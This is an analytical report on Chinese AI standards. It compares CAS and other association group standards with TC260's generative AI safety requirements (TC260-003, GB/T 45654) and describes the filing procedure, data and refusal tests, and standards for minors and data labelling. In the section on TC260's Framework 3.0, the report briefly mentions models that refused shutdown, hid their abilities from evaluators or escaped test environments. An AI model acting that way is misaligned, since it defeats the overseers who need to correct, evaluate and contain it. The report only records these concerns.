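# China Association for Standardization group standards and the national AI standards of TC260

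## The two bodies and the rules that rank their standards

A technical standard sets common requirements for a product, a service or a way of working. In China, both government bodies and associations issue standards, and some from each can apply to artificial intelligence. The China Association for Standardization (CAS) issues its own voluntary standards, which carry the prefix T/CAS. The National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee (TC260) drafts national standards on cybersecurity, and in 2024 it wrote safety requirements for generative AI services.

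TC260 has written requirements for services such as public chatbots in China. CAS or another association may publish a standard for the same product, and a company's customers may insist on it. Chinese law is fairly clear about which of the two the company must follow. It leaves open whether associations' standards feed into the national ones, overlap with them, or fill gaps in them.

### CAS and TC260

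CAS is a public society, not a government office. *PRC Standards System*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), dates it to 1978 and states that the Ministry of Civil Affairs approved it and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR, 国家市场监督管理总局) leads it. ANSI counts more than 30,000 individual members and 400 institutional ones. ANSI's list of the association's main activities includes seminars, policy research, training and certification services, but not writing standards. *Who is who in the Chinese standardization*, from SESEC, a European project that posts a standards expert to China, also places CAS under SAMR and adds that the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards body, guides it.

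CAS is legally a society, but it has close ties to the state. Those ties do not fit easily with the official description of association standards as the part of the system that market participants write for themselves.

TC260 is fully part of the state system. According to ANSI, SAC administers the national technical committees, and according to SESEC, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guides TC260's work. This matters to a chatbot company because the same regulator runs the filing procedure, in which a provider submits its service with a safety assessment.

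The committee's role rests on Article 16 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), the Standardization Law. A committee of interested parties, or an expert group where no committee exists, has to draft and review recommended standards. For mandatory standards, the Chinese text makes the use of a committee optional. (The English version in SESEC's *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017) wrongly has "shall".)

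TC260 cannot issue national standards itself, because that power belongs to a higher authority. It can publish technical documents in its own name, such as TC260-003, its 2024 requirements for generative AI, but the law's ranking of standards does not include them.

### Which standards bind a company

The revised Standardization Law, in force since January 2018, sets out five levels of standard: national, industry, local, group and enterprise. Group standards are issued by associations or societies, and some English sources call them "association standards". National standards are either mandatory (GB) or recommended (GB/T). A third kind of national document, the guiding technical document (GB/Z), is not on the law's list.

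| Kind of document | Who issues it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Yes |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | SAC | Not by itself |
| Guiding technical document (GB/Z) | SAC | No |
| Industry standard | The ministry in charge of the sector | Not by itself |
| Local standard | Provincial standards authorities, and city ones with provincial approval | Not by itself |
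| Group standard (T/) | An association or society | Only those who agree to it |
| Enterprise standard | A company, alone or with others | The company, once it declares that it follows the standard |

Only mandatory standards, in the top row, bind everyone. Under Article 25, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. Offenders face penalties under the product quality and consumer protection laws, a mark on their credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution. SAMR's 2020 measures on mandatory national standards (*强制性国家标准管理办法*) also require each such standard to have a named department to supervise it and a legal basis for punishing violations.

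GB/Z documents, which appear to be the weakest of the national texts, can become GB/T standards. ANSI (2026) reported in its summer newsletter on China that some had recently been converted, and that seven new GB/Z documents had been published on how AI agents connect with one another.

The chatbot company must follow every mandatory standard that applies to its service. GB/T 45654, the national standard on generative AI that followed TC260-003, is only recommended, so the Standardization Law alone does not compel anyone to follow it, or to follow a T/CAS standard. Any reason for the company to prioritize one over the other must come from outside this law, and for GB/T 45654 it comes from the filing procedure.

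That result is odd, because Article 10 calls for mandatory standards where technical requirements protect national security, health, life or property, and at least some safety requirements for a public chatbot would seem to belong there. This may change. In September 2026 SAMR announced that it would turn recommended standards that concern safety into mandatory ones during the current five-year plan, as National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) reported in *市场监管总局：将制修订不少于2万项国家标准* (2026). SAMR also plans to write or revise at least 20,000 national standards, at least 1,000 of them mandatory. The newspaper's short report names no AI standard among the candidates.

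### What an association may write

Ministries have less freedom than associations to write standards. Under SAMR's 2023 measures on industry standards (*行业标准管理办法*), a ministry should not write an industry standard where a recommended national standard already exists or where the requirement cuts across several sectors. The law does not restrict associations in this way. Article 18 requires only that group standards meet "the needs of market and innovation" (SESEC's translation) and that associations write them in an open, transparent and fair way.

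Article 21 also sets a low minimum for group standards. Their technical requirements may not fall below those of mandatory national standards, but the state only "encourages" associations to exceed recommended ones. Read strictly, this means an association could lawfully publish a chatbot standard weaker than GB/T 45654, which is a recommended standard, though the result would be of little use to a provider preparing a filing. If a group standard falls below a mandatory standard and the association will not correct it, provincial or higher authorities can abolish the group standard.

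More detailed Regulations on group standards followed the law. SESEC's *Chinese Standards*, a table of the rules in this field, dates them to 9 January 2019. Associations base their own management rules on the law and these Regulations, and those rules show how the associations understand their place. CAS's own rules would be the best example, but neither ANSI's nor SESEC's profile of CAS describes how it approves a T/CAS standard. Other associations have published their rules, which give a fair idea of the usual steps but do not bind CAS.

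The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association (上海市人工智能行业协会) accepts proposals for standards from members and non-members. Its secretariat has experts assess whether the proposed standard is necessary and feasible. A drafting group from at least two organisations then writes the text, usually within twelve months, and the secretariat opens it to public comment for at least 30 days. Three quarters of a review panel must vote in favour before the association's secretary-general can approve it, and no government body has to agree at any stage.

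The Shanghai rules also allow the association to write standards on matters that national, industry and local standards do not cover or cover too loosely. It may set stricter requirements than existing standards do, and it may write guides and technical specifications. The association encourages applications to convert its mature standards into national or industry standards.

Other associations set different limits. The Chongqing Artificial Intelligence Society (重庆市人工智能学会), citing the 2019 Regulations, does not allow its standards to conflict with any national or industry standards. This is stricter than the law requires, because it includes recommended standards. However, a stricter requirement need not count as a conflict, since a company can usually satisfy both standards by meeting the stricter one. The China Society of Automotive Engineers (中国汽车工程学会, 2018) describes its standards as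 a supplement to national and industry standards, generally on matters that those do not yet cover and that the car industry urgently needs settled.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A group standard becomes binding most directly when a company declares that it follows it. Article 27 requires an enterprise to disclose which standards it follows, including group standards, and its products and services must then meet them. If they don't, Article 36 makes the enterprise civilly liable, as it would be for breaking a mandatory standard. A chatbot company that advertises compliance with a T/CAS standard therefore takes on a legal duty it was free to avoid.

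A contract can also make a group standard binding. If a bank buys a chatbot on condition that it meets a group standard, failure to meet the standard is a breach of contract, whatever the standard's rank. A tender can impose the requirement earlier by excluding bidders who do not comply. Certification adds further pressure, because customers may come to expect the certificate, and the association often controls who may grant it. In Shanghai, anyone who wants to run training, testing or certification based on the AI association's standards needs the association's approval.

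SAC encourages associations to pursue these routes through *团体标准组织综合绩效评价指标体系*, a scoring scheme for associations that write standards, which its secretariat issued in August 2024. An association can earn up to eight points when testing, evaluation and certification bodies use its standards, and up to five when government departments adopt them in policy, administration or procurement. It can earn up to three points for their use in tenders and contracts, and up to three more when companies publicly declare that they follow them. An association can also score when a national standard incorporates the content of a group standard, which is done through a separate adoption procedure.

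Public authorities can do more than any customer to make companies follow a voluntary document. When a regulator cites one in its rules, or accepts compliance with it as evidence that a service is safe, the companies it regulates have little real choice but to comply. Regulators can in principle use group standards this way, but TC260 has a large advantage because the regulator that guides its work also decides on filings.

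### The new code for associations

SAMR is tightening the rules for associations by revising GB/T 20004, a recommended national standard on good practice. The existing standard consists of a 2016 guide and a 2018 companion part on evaluation. The May 2026 draft, which SESEC translated as *Association Standardization* (2026), merges the two and replaces much of the advice with requirements. CAS and SAMR are both among the drafting organisations, so CAS helped write the rules that will apply to it.

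Under the draft, the core technical content of a group standard may not duplicate existing national, industry, local or group standards by more than 30 per cent. This would rule out a T/CAS standard that simply restated GB/T 45654. But the count excludes cited content when new projects are evaluated, and an association can still build on a national standard by listing it as a normative reference, a document that readers need in order to apply the text, so the cap limits copying much more than it limits dependence. SAC's 2024 scoring scheme already treated the same 30 per cent limit as a basic condition.

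The draft also lists general matters, including terminology, units, statistical methods and "safety", on which associations should normally follow national standards and make no provisions of their own. Given the other items on the list, "safety" more likely refers to general safety principles than to every safety requirement for a particular product. Taken literally, however, it would discourage any group standard on AI safety, and TC260 could use that reading to oppose one.

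The draft keeps the law's minimum technical level and strengthens its encouragement to go further, saying that a group standard's core requirements "should" be higher than those of recommended standards. Associations would have to review each standard, as a rule within three years, to check whether its technical level has fallen clearly below the national standards or whether it now largely repeats them. The draft would also formalise the ways group standards gain practical force. An association may promote its standards for use in procurement, regulation and contracts if it explains how they relate to the law and to national standards, and it may set up voluntary certification schemes based on them.

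SAMR issued the final code on 10 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to CCTV News (央视新闻) in *从“指南”到“规范” 新国标为团体标准化工作提出明确要求* (2026). Zhu Xianghua, listed first among the draft's drafters, told the broadcaster that associations must stay within their registered field of business and may not contradict the technical requirements of mandatory standards. At least three member organisations must put forward each proposal. It is unclear from CCTV's report whether the final code keeps the draft's 30 per cent cap unchanged, because the report does not mention it.

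The code is a GB/T, so it is only a recommended standard. Its force will come from SAMR, which plans a nationwide clean-up of the associations that write standards. In June, CAS and eleven other societies had already publicly pledged to stop improper fees and to review every standard more than three years old, as Gao (高, 2026) reported in *12家科技社团发起团体标准高质量发展行动倡议*. SAMR and the China Association for Science and Technology guided that pledge.

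The clean-up also shows that the rules are an incomplete guide to what associations do. CCTV reports that by the end of August 2026, 8,048 associations had registered on the national platform and published more than 131,000 group standards. In the first half of the year, pilot campaigns in just five provinces and cities led to the abolition of 6,671 standards that broke the rules, equal to about 5 per cent of the national total. The rules had been in place for years while associations wrote those standards. They permit an association to go beyond TC260's requirements, cover what TC260 has left out, or offer its text for national use. Finding out which of these things associations do in AI requires examining the standards themselves and the record of who drafted and adopted them.

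## What TC260 requires of generative AI services

TC260's safety requirements for generative AI services went through four versions in eighteen months. The committee published a draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), in October 2023. It issued the final text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), as TC260-003 on 29 February 2024. A draft national standard on the same subject, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), followed in May 2024. SAMR and SAC issued the finished national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as GB/T 45654 on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November.

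Most of the numbers in GB/T 45654 were already in the first draft. The versions differ more in how strictly they require those numbers and in a few clauses that were added or removed.

### How a non-binding text became part of filing

The legal duty to assess a service comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other state bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment from providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. It leaves the procedure and criteria vague, according to *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a commentary written for the policy blog Geopolitechs on the day TC260-003 appeared.

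The general provisions of TC260-003 state that it supports the Interim Measures. They direct providers to assess themselves using the methods in its ninth chapter and submit the assessment report when they file. The October 2023 draft was more explicit, requiring providers to check themselves against each requirement before they applied.

TC260-003 has no legal force. Geopolitechs argues that Chinese regulators back some technical documents so strongly that companies follow them anyway, and that TC260-003 was one of them because no other official text at the time dealt specifically with the security of generative AI. That seems right, since a provider could in theory devise its own assessment but would then have to persuade the regulator that it was as good as the committee's.

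TC260-003 does not require a service to meet every provision. For each one, the provider records "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. Where the service does not conform, the provider can show that another measure achieves the same effect, or describe what it has done so far and how it will meet the requirement later. The overall result of a report with some failures is that the service partially meets the requirements, and nothing in TC260-003 bars such a service from filing. None of the four versions specifies how many failures the regulator will tolerate. A provider cannot realistically avoid the assessment itself. If the company does it in-house, at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign it.

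By 31 October 2026 providers had filed 1,245 services, and local offices had registered another 955 applications through a lighter procedure, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办) announced in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Registration is for applications that call a model someone else has already filed. Both kinds of service must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

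The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau describes filing as an entry procedure and not proof of safety, National Business Daily reported in December 2026. The bureau also warned that companies building on a filed model do not inherit its compliance. If they serve the public, they need their own registration and assessment.

### The requirements in order

Under TC260-003, a provider must assess each source of training data before collecting from it, and may not collect if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". That phrase covers 29 of the 31 risks in the document's appendix, including copyright infringement and age discrimination as well as pornography and political offences. The provider must check each source again after collection, and may not train on data from a source over the limit. It must then filter all the data it has kept.

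The other data rules mostly require documentation. Providers need a licence for open-source data. For purchased data, they need a contract and the supplier's commitments on source and quality. They must keep collection records for data they gather themselves, and may not include web pages that block crawlers. Personal information requires consent, and sensitive information requires separate consent. Data labellers must be trained and examined, and nobody may both label and review in the same task. A reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model safer.

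TC260-003 requires providers to treat the safety of a model's output as one of the main measures of success in training. They must also use technical means to make answers more accurate and useful. If they build on another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt), that model must already be on file with the regulator.

The safety measures cover the service in operation. A provider must disclose the service's limitations, accept complaints, have enough staff to monitor quality, and let users opt out within four clicks of having their inputs used for training. It must also allow guardians to set limits for minors and add protection for uses such as medical information. The service must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. Users who enter illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row, or five times in a day, face suspension.

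The appendix lists the 31 risks in five groups. These risks determine what goes into the keyword library, which filters text, and the question banks, which test the model. The minimum sizes of the library and question banks, given below, are the same in all four versions.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | "Should refuse" questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
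| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, use of a likeness | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
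| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical answers | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Whole library or bank | 31 | | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

The minimums for individual risks add up to only 2,500 keywords, 1,130 test questions and 340 questions the model should refuse, so providers choose which risks most of the keywords and many of the questions cover.

A fourth collection has at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse. They cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that refused all questions about Chinese history would do badly on this collection.

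### One assessment worked through

Suppose a company trains a Chinese-language, text-only chatbot and prepares to file it under TC260-003. It samples 1,000 pages from a web forum and finds listed content on 60 of them. That is 6 per cent, so the forum is out. A news archive has 30 bad pages in 1,000 and stays in. (The document sets no sample size for checking sources, so 1,000 is the company's own choice.)

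After filtering, the company has 20 million documents. Its staff must read at least 4,000, drawn at random, and 96 per cent must be clean, which allows 160 bad ones. Software then checks at least a tenth of the documents, or two million. Of these, 98 per cent must pass, so the software may flag no more than 40,000.

The company next asks the model 1,000 questions from its test bank. People judge the answers, and at least 900 must be free of all 31 risks. The company repeats the test twice with the same sample size and pass mark, first using keyword checks and then a classification model, a program that sorts text into categories. Finally, it asks the model 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 285 of the first set and no more than 15 of the second.

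Meeting the 5 per cent limit on sources would not be enough for the company to pass the manual check. If every source were exactly at the limit, about 5 per cent of the unfiltered documents would be bad, and the check allows only 4 per cent. The company would have to filter out enough bad documents to meet the 4 per cent limit.

A more serious weakness is that the pass marks apply to whole samples and not to each risk. A model that failed every question about separatism, a subject the Chinese state cares about a great deal, would probably pass both tests if it handled everything else perfectly. If the bank of 2,000 questions contained the minimum of 50 on separatism, about 25 would appear in the sample of 1,000, far below the 100 bad answers allowed. In the refusal test, about 12 would appear among the 300 questions, and the limit is 15.

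A regulator would probably not accept that, so the provider's own figures aren't enough. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies has described a fuller system, in which third parties verify companies' self-assessments and regulators carry out spot checks. China National Radio's website (央广网) published his remarks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

### From TC260-003 to GB/T 45654

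The national standard grew out of TC260's own work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated all four versions, notes in its edition of *Cybersecurity Technology* that the drafters based GB/T 45654 on the technical document of February 2024. The China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre head both lists of drafting organisations, and Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud are on both. The China Association for Standardization is on neither. (The "CAS" in the English list for TC260-003 is the Chinese Academy of Sciences.)

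"Required" in the table means that a provider must meet the clause to conform to the document, whatever the document's legal rank.

| Clause | Draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | Draft national standard, May 2024 | GB/T 45654, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources over 5 per cent | Blacklist | Do not collect or train on | Same | Same |
| 90 per cent of answers free of listed risks | Required | Required | For reference | Required |
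| Pass rates for training data; refusal rates | Required | Required | For reference | For reference |
| Sizes of keyword library and question banks | Required | Recommended | For reference | For reference |
| Another company's foundation model | Must be on file, even for development | Must be on file if used in a service | No rule | No rule |
| Supply chain for chips and software | No rule | Assess it | Assess it | No rule |
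| Suspension of users | No rule | After three inputs in a row or five in a day | Provider sets the number | Provider sets the number |
| Regular checks of the model for backdoors | No rule | No rule | No rule | Required |
| Models that run on a user's device | No rule | No rule | No rule | Required measures |

TC260-003 kept the October draft's figures for keywords and test questions, as Geopolitechs reported, but turned them into recommendations, worded with "should". Failing a "should" clause does not affect the overall verdict, so a company with 6,000 keywords instead of 10,000 could still report that it fully met the requirements.

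GB/T 45654 moves the sizes, and most of the pass marks, to an appendix marked "for reference". In CSET's translations, that appendix grew from four pages in the 2024 draft to twenty-five in the final standard. Under its procedures, the assessor samples at least a tenth of the records on data sources, looks for collection records on 1,000 items the provider gathered itself, and interviews the person in charge of intellectual property. Each part ends with a rule for judging the result compliant or non-compliant. Although the "for reference" label suggests a weaker requirement, assessors who want a method will presumably use this one.

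The list of 31 risks was a binding appendix in TC260-003 but is now also "for reference". This changes little, because the 90 per cent rule in the body of the standard counts any of the 31 as a failure.

Some requirements got stricter. The manual check now samples 4,000 items from each type of training data, so a service trained on text and images needs 8,000. The test banks should cover every language the service supports. The list of uses that need extra protection now includes social governance and public security. For a model on a phone or other device, the provider must include a module that reviews output and keeps safety logs, and must update its keywords whenever the device is online. The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办) counted only three phone-based services among the 133 that completed filing in September and October 2026.

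Geopolitechs had raised concerns about the rule on filed foundation models because many Chinese start-ups were then building on Llama 2, an American model. The rule's removal from the national standard may matter less than it seems, because the lighter registration route is open only to applications that call a filed model. A company building on an unfiled model would presumably have to file its service in full.

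The national standard also dropped a passage in TC260-003 that told providers to watch for AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to make malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons. TC260-003 had set no measurable test for these risks.

CSET describes the final standard, GB/T 45654, as adding much more detail on preventing the use of personal information and copyrighted works in training data without permission, and the new checking procedures support that description. But under TC260-003 and the 2024 draft, providers were to look for infringement risks before training and leave out infringing data. GB/T 45654 replaces this with a general rule against infringing other people's rights.

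SAMR and SAC do not appear to have amended GB/T 45654 as of early December 2026.

### The companion texts

GB/T 45654 refers to two other recommended standards for more detail. GB/T 45652 covers the data used for pre-training and fine-tuning, and GB/T 45674 covers data annotation, the labelling of examples from which a model learns. CSET (2025) summarises the April 2024 drafts of both as safety rules for those two stages of development. Both standards expand on parts of GB/T 45654 rather than setting up a separate scheme.

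A mandatory standard, GB 45438, covers content labelling. TC260's October 2023 draft listed the required labels, including visible notices, hidden watermarks and file metadata, and cited a TC260 practice guide. GB/T 45654 only requires labels to meet the relevant national rules and standards.

TC260's newest text, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is much broader. The committee released it on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua (新华网) reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Versions 1.0 and 2.0 appeared in 2024 and 2025. The framework sorts risks into those inside the technology, those that arise in its use, and wider effects on society, and proposes technical and administrative responses.

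Version 3.0 covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, in far more depth. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of test environments into real outside systems. It therefore brings back, in much more detail, the concern with deception that was dropped from GB/T 45654. The framework also lists the interruption of chip supplies, another subject dropped from that national standard, as a risk.

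The framework is non-binding guidance, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to judge companies against it, according to an interview that the Chinese-Canadian news site 华侨网 reposted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). TC260-003 gained its influence in much the same way, but it was backed by the filing procedure, and the framework so far has nothing as concrete. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told 央广网 that associations could also help by bringing users and security firms together to write group standards, and even industry and national standards.

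### Doubts about compliance

CSET doubts that companies will follow all this closely while they are rushing to develop new models. In its May 2026 translation of GB/T 45654, it again questioned how enforceable the stricter measures are. It also criticises TC260 for publishing the standards late. TC260 posted the full text of GB/T 45654 on 30 June 2025, two months after issuing it, which still left providers four months to prepare. By 19 December 2025, nearly eight months after the two companion standards were issued, CSET had found no public full text of either.

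CSET offers no data on compliance, but Wang Zhiwei, of the Chinese internet regulator's data and technology support centre, has since given its doubts some support. He told 央广网 that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. GB/T 45654, which requires providers to check their models for backdoors, had by then been in effect for ten months.

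The police inspected filed and registered services during 2026. According to National Business Daily, they found that most operators focused on reducing the model's wrong outputs and had little verifiable control over where data and outputs went or how people used them. The most common forms of sham compliance were unused security equipment and rules that were never carried out. The police gave no figures, so the scale is unclear. Their main finding is consistent with the standards, because nearly all the numerical pass marks measure the content of the training data or the model's answers, and companies seem to have worked hardest on what the assessment measures.

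## How group standards on AI compare with the national texts

CAS has published at least one standard related to AI, but it covers smart homes, not AI models. It is the only related CAS standard that appears in web searches, though CAS's own catalogue may well list others. Any comparison with TC260's requirements therefore has to rely on standards from other associations, which may not be typical of CAS.

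### CAS and the smart home

CAS issued T/CAS 979—2024, *Technology specification of intelligent home appliances scenarios projects*, on 28 November 2024, and it took effect the same day. A "scenario" is a group of devices that work together, such as the lock, lights and speaker that respond when someone comes home. The standard covers everything from design and installation to after-sales service. Wireless communication must respond within one second and wired within half a second, and scenarios must keep working when the network is down.

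The examples in an appendix to T/CAS 979 include a kitchen system that suggests menus to suit the family's health and a water heater that learns when people wash. The standard advises installers to mount the control panel 1.2 to 1.4 metres above the floor, but none of its requirements concerns training data or the answers a voice assistant gives. If the chatbot company put its model into a smart speaker, TC260's requirements would apply to the speaker's answers.

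T/CAS 979 has five normative references. Four are recommended national standards, on personal information, voice control, fingerprint readers and gesture control. The fifth is CAS's own T/CAS 579—2022, a model for grading how intelligent a smart home is. T/CAS 979 relies on TC260's work for personal information but not for AI. It requires smart-home scenarios to comply with TC260's personal information standard, GB/T 35273, but does not cite TC260-003, which had been out for nine months.

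T/CAS 579 sounds closer to AI, but it came out about two years before TC260-003. A national standard now addresses a similar subject by grading how intelligent devices are, partly to expose products falsely presented as smart, according to 钛媒体's *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*, a June 2026 news item. It is unclear whether that standard covers whole homes or only single devices.

According to the opening pages of T/CAS 979, any organisation or individual in China may propose a CAS standard. CAS then opens the draft to public comment. To be approved, the draft needs the votes of at least 75 per cent of the experts and members at the review meeting. The Shanghai AI association sets the same threshold.

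Other associations besides CAS are also developing group standards on AI. In April 2026 the China Household Electrical Appliances Association (中国家用电器协会) invited comments on its plan for a standard on AI agents in home appliances that connect over mobile networks. This is a joint plan with the China Communications Standards Association, and the two associations' other three joint plans concern links between smart homes and connected cars.

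### Data labelling

Some associations have covered subjects much closer to TC260's. The China Electronics Chamber of Commerce (中国电子商会) drafted *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南*, a compliance guide on data labelling, in July 2025, three months after SAMR and SAC issued GB/T 45674, the national standard on data labelling for generative AI. The chamber's guide applies to data labelling for any kind of AI and covers the data from collection to deletion. It also includes a model contract and a consent form.

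Several of the chamber's rules closely match the rules on labelling and training data in TC260-003, the forerunner of the national standards:

| Subject | TC260-003 | The chamber's draft guide |
|---|---|---|
| Separate roles | Nobody may both label and review in the same task | Labelling, review, re-inspection and final inspection are separate jobs |
| Review of labels | A reviewer approves every safety label | All labels checked for completeness, and a sample for accuracy |
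| Data from websites | No pages that block crawlers | Follow each site's crawler rules |
| Purchased data | Contract, with the supplier's commitments on source and quality | Contract, and a check that the supplier's sources comply |

The second row matters most to the chatbot company. Suppose its staff write 10,000 safety labels for publicly available text. Under TC260-003, a reviewer must approve all 10,000. The chamber's guide sorts data into three levels of sensitivity and puts public text in the lowest. At that level, it requires a basic completeness check of every label, but it sets no minimum sample for the accuracy review and requires the final inspection to cover only 500 labels. A company that followed the guide alone would fall short of TC260's rule, but it could satisfy both texts by reviewing all 10,000 labels.

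The draft is also inconsistent about label accuracy. Its normative appendix sets a minimum of 98 per cent, while a clause in the main text recommends an error rate of no more than 0.1 per cent. For 10,000 labels, the first allows 200 mistakes and the second allows 10. The model contract uses the 98 per cent figure, so a client could enforce that one if the parties signed the contract as drafted.

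Another clause tells labelling companies to avoid labelling content that violates "socialist core values", discriminates or spreads false information. Read literally, this would rule out much of the safety labelling that TC260 wants, because people often have to label such content before a model can learn to refuse it. Political content is central to that work, and CSET's introduction to the draft of GB/T 45674 notes that "safety" in that draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The chamber's drafters probably meant, but did not write, that labellers should not approve or promote such material.

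The guide lists GB/T 45674, one of TC260's three standards on generative AI, as a normative reference, but none of its clauses uses it. The clauses do use other national standards on the list, such as GB/T 35273 for privacy assessments. The guide does not cite TC260's other two generative AI standards, GB/T 45654 and GB/T 45652, although both deal with the safety of training data.

The drafters argue in their explanatory note (2025) that the industry needed another standard because existing ones concentrate on technology, safety or workflow, and none is devoted to legal compliance in labelling. This argument has some merit. The contract, the consent form and the rules on deleting data after a project would be useful to a small labelling firm, and a compliance guide can reasonably bring together rules from several places.

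The drafters' survey of existing standards is less thorough than it should be, though. It omits GB/T 45654 and GB/T 45652, and it lists GB/T 45674 as still out for comment, although the same note elsewhere cites the finished 2025 standard as a basis for the guide. The drafters also state that the guide conflicts with no national, industry or local standard, but they don't compare clauses to support this. Some of them may not have been able to, since CSET had still found no public full text of GB/T 45674 that December.

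Local associations are also writing standards on these subjects. The Xi'an Metrology, Standards, Testing and Certification Association (西安市计量标准检测认证协会) has prepared T/XJBX 0218—2026, on data security governance for generative AI.

### Services for children

TC260-003 deals with minors only briefly, but the Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC, 中国网络空间安全协会) has written a separate standard on them, T/CSAC 023—2025, *Guidelines for providing generative artificial intelligence services to minors*. CSAC issued it on 31 October 2025, the day before GB/T 45654 took effect, and it came into force on 1 December.

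CSAC builds on the national standards much more directly than the chamber does. Its guidelines take several definitions from GB/T 45654 and tell providers to filter all their training data according to that standard. They cite GB/T 45652 for the 5 per cent limit on illegal and unhealthy content in original datasets, and GB/T 45674 for managing labelling staff. The three national standards came out six months before CSAC's text, so they do not depend on it.

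The most concrete addition is CSAC's advice against using generative AI in voice-operated devices made specifically for children under eight. TC260-003 would allow the chatbot company to sell a talking toy for six-year-olds with safeguards such as guardian controls, while CSAC's guidelines would advise it to leave the generative model out.

For older children, the guidelines cover the design of the service. They describe ways to identify minors, from identity documents to date-of-birth pop-ups. They recommend a "minors' mode" that coordinates the phone, the app and the app store, with controls over time, content and permissions. Providers should consider restricting AI companions and the creation of personal agents, and should watch for emotional dependence. They need a guardian's consent before they train a model on personal information entered by a child under 14. CSAC also encourages providers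 to work out spending limits suited to a child's legal capacity and to set up refund procedures.

These are real additions, but most are recommendations, and they are hard to test. The guidelines treat a service as aimed at minors if it has a "huge" number of young users or may affect them significantly, but they give no figure for "huge". An annex prohibits content such as encouraging self-harm, bullying children or helping them commit crimes, but it sets no pass rate for a model's answers, whereas GB/T 45654 has its 90 per cent rule. A provider that follows CSAC's advice therefore still has no agreed way to show that its chatbot is safe for minors.

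CSAC's guidelines seem stricter in one place than CSAC intended. Right after the 5 per cent limit, they say that providers should not train on datasets containing illegal or unhealthy content. Read literally, this rules out any such content, whereas the manual check in the national standard allows up to 4 per cent in the sample. No company could guarantee that 20 million documents contain none. CSAC's annex of legal sources also mistakenly prints two articles of the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI under the title of an earlier regulation on deepfakes.

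Such gaps are probably common. 郑, 张 and 张 (2025), in *Research on the Standardization Development Status, Challenges, and Countermeasures*, reviewed work on generative AI standards in China and abroad and concluded that there were clearly too few standards for the technology and its applications.

The Internet Society of China (中国互联网协会) has been particularly active in filling gaps in the national standards. In July 2025 it issued T/ISC 0080—2025, a guide to compliance management for general-purpose large models. On 26 December it issued T/ISC 0094—2025, on what AI agents should be able to do in different applications. The seven national standards on how agents connect did not come out until June 2026 (第一财经, *AI进化速递丨《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, 2026). The society's standard covers agents' abilities and the national series covers their connections, so the two look more complementary than competing.

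### Testing large models

Both national and group standards cover the evaluation of large models. SAMR and SAC issued the national standard, GB/T 45288.2—2025, on 28 February 2025, with immediate effect. Two weeks later the Internet Society of China issued T/ISC 0076—2025, a group standard on technical requirements and testing methods for large pre-trained models, which took effect on 14 April.

The national standard divides its metrics into understanding (about seven pages) and generation (about three), and then describes test methods and datasets. The society's standard contains test methods and also sets technical requirements for the model, so its purpose is somewhat wider. A testing laboratory can use either standard to evaluate the same kind of product.

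Judging by the dates, the two groups of drafters seem to have worked in parallel. *Large scale model testing standard set for China* (Wang, 2023) reports that at a Shanghai conference in July 2023, Chinese officials and companies launched work on a national standard for testing large models. The society can hardly have written its whole standard in the two weeks after the national one appeared. Its drafters may have seen earlier national drafts, or may simply have worked on the same problem. The national standard came out too early to cite the society's finished one.

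SESEC attributes GB/T 45288.2 to SC42, the AI subcommittee of the national information technology committee, not to TC260, and says the standard is meant to provide a unified benchmark system for large models. SC42's tests measure ability and are separate from TC260's safety tests. A chatbot that understands legal documents well could still fail TC260's assessment by answering questions it should refuse.

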